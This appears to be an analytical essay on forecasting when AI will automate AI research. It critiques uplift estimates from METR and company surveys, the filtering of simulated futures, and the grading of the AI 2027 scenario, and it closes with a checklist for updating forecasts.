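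Tadepalli previously thought a 7x uplift could explain most of the acceleration, but now finds its implications implausible. In the same model, a company with that uplift would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experiment compute, than give up its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40 percent of headcount or 30 percent of compute. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent.

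However, the OpenAI question compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI. GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the full uplift must be larger, and Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be above 1.3x. The survey is a good reason to doubt the 12x that Anthropic's staff report, but it doesn't show that AI's contribution is negligible. Asking Anthropic's researchers the same question, with no AI as the baseline, would be an easy way to check the 1.7x.

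### Few survivors and a noisy target

Less than 4 percent of 1,000 simulated futures is fewer than 40, and a narrow window around 1.7x would keep even fewer. With 36 futures left, sampling error alone means the true median could plausibly lie anywhere between the 12th and 25th of their dates in chronological order. The modeller can reduce this error by running more simulations.

Running more simulations won't correct the guesses they are based on. The surviving simulations come from the extremes of the forecasters' ranges, and forecasters usually think hardest about the middle. For example, the February date depends on whether unusually fast coding progress tends to come with unusually good taste. This correlation was an assumption, and it affects the extreme futures much more than the median one.

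Matching a noisy estimate too closely causes a different error. For example, the August forecast for November might have had a median of 1.25x and a 4 percent chance of at least 1.7x, while the 1.7x estimate has an error factor of 1.3, roughly what METR's range implies. If both distributions are normal in log units, combining them gives a best estimate of about 1.4x and only a 7 percent chance that the true value is 1.7x or more. Keeping only futures at 1.7x discards the earlier forecast's information about which values were likely.

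That calculation relies on the August forecast, which the November result gives good reason to trust less. A modeller who thinks the old ranges were simply too narrow should end up nearer 1.7x. Either way, publishing the filtered median for several values, such as 1.3x, 1.7x and 2.4x, would show readers how much the date depends on the measurement.

### Relying on redacted evidence

Outsiders cannot check the most important number in this update, because the 80 percent is METR's guess and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Someone could reasonably object that the forecasters put a guess into a detailed model and got a date that looks far more precise than the guess.

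Lifland and colleagues present the result as what follows if METR is right. They published quickly because they considered the topic urgent. They acknowledge that the modelling might contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to change their main conclusions. They say METR's report was the biggest influence on their forecasts, but not the only one.

Their best answer to the objection is the research taste extrapolation, which uses the recent pace of progress, whatever caused it, and still gives a date in 2027. Even a large error in the 80 percent figure wouldn't change that result, but an error in the pace would, and most of the other extrapolations also use data from Anthropic. The case for expecting the milestone much sooner than the August forecasts did is therefore fairly strong, but the case for February in particular is weak.

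Mowshowitz (2026) updated less on the same evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.

### One parameter in a second model

Tadepalli points out that METR studied the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time, he adds, often doubt the step after that, because they think AI will still need data from the outside world to master other kinds of work. The filtered model gives dates for TED-AI, but they depend on its assumption that this later step resembles the earlier ones.

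ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tested a related assumption. The post adapts the AI Futures Project's November model and divides research taste into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results still hold at large scale. The other, which the post calls validity, is choosing measures of success that reflect what people really want from an AI. Researchers can check the first skill by running the larger experiment, but validity is much harder to check and so probably harder to train.

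If both skills improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If validity improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, it arrives in February 2029. METR's main estimate gives almost no reason to prefer either date, because it concerns well-specified tasks, which depend little on validity. The June date is close to the AI Futures Project's median, but this is weak confirmation because the two models share most of their structure. The 20-month difference is more informative because it shows that the date depends on how fast validity improves, an assumption that filtering on METR's figure could not have tested.

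### Grading a written scenario

A written scenario is like one simulated future, but with far more detail. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI progress from 2025 through 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, although their median dates were later.

Forecasters can update a single scenario by changing its speed, but not by filtering. The AI Futures Project describes Kokotajlo's method as writing a concrete trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are roughly following it, and then speeding up or slowing down the rest. If an indicator takes 16 months to rise by the amount the scenario predicted for 12, events are moving at 75 percent of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* reaches automated coding about 21 months after its publication in April 2025. At 75 percent of the pace, that would take 28 months, which matches Kokotajlo's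 mid-2027 date.

The result depends on how the forecasters average the indicators. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that overall progress was about 65 percent as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58 to 66 percent, while the median over individual predictions was 84 percent. A pace of 58 percent corresponds to automated coding in April 2028, and a pace of 84 percent to May 2027. More data raised the main estimate to about 75 percent in July.

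Then in November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. These grades are compatible because the scenario covers many things:

| Observable | Reality compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| Quantitative indicators on average (August) | 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace |
| AI-driven acceleration (November) | Five months ahead |
| Length of real tasks AI can do inside OpenAI and Google, at 80 percent success (November) | Shorter by factors of 111 and 114 |
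| China's lag behind the leading American company (August) | About seven months, close to the predicted six |
| Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects (August) | Had apparently not happened |
| Public concern about AI (August) | Far behind, and the largest error |

A scenario implicitly assumes how its observables relate, such as how long a task AI can do by the time it speeds up research by a given amount. Naam's figures on real tasks suggest that this assumed relationship was wrong. AI may be speeding up research by doing many shorter pieces of work while people connect them. Changing the scenario's speed can't correct that kind of error because it moves all the observables together, so the forecaster has to change the relationship itself, as they would a faulty equation in a model.

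The same shortfall can mean a long or short delay, depending on how fast the horizon doubles. A factor of 111 is about 6.8 doublings, which take 27 months if the horizon doubles every four months but 7 months if it doubles every month. On a curve as steep as the one in *AI 2027*, a large shortfall may therefore mean a fairly short delay.

Some changes in the grades reflect better measurement rather than faster progress. In August, the AI Futures Project found that AI's uplift to software research was progressing much more slowly, relative to the scenario, than the other indicators, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of what uplift had been when the scenario began. Three months later, the closely related measure of acceleration was ahead. Most of this reversal came from replacing the forecasters' own estimate with one based on METR's work inside Anthropic, although AI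 research probably also sped up in those months.

### A checklist for updating

1. Record predictions before the measurement, together with the exact definition, the starting value and the source that will settle the question. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting value of $4.7 billion, partly from old data, when the real one was about $6.4 billion. Even someone who correctly foresaw growth of nearly fivefold would have forecast only about $22 billion.

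2. Check that the recorded predictions differ between the rivals. In the same survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so the results did little to show whose timelines were better. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded a sharper contrast for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. The AI researcher Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

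3. Choose parameters without seeing the dates they produce. This is hardest after a surprising result, when everyone knows which direction would make the model look better. Forecasters can write down the new ranges and the reasons for them first, and run the model afterwards.

4. State the size of every error, and use it in the filter. Repeat the filtering at the low and high ends of the measurement's range, and report how many simulated futures survive each time.

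5. Keep one measurement out of the filter and use it as a test. A modeller could filter on the November acceleration alone, see what the survivors imply for May, and compare that with the best estimate for May. A large mismatch would be a warning about the model before anyone relied on its forecast.

6. Rerun the update in a second model with different equations and, where possible, different inputs. If the date changes a lot, find the assumption responsible and look for an observable that would test it.
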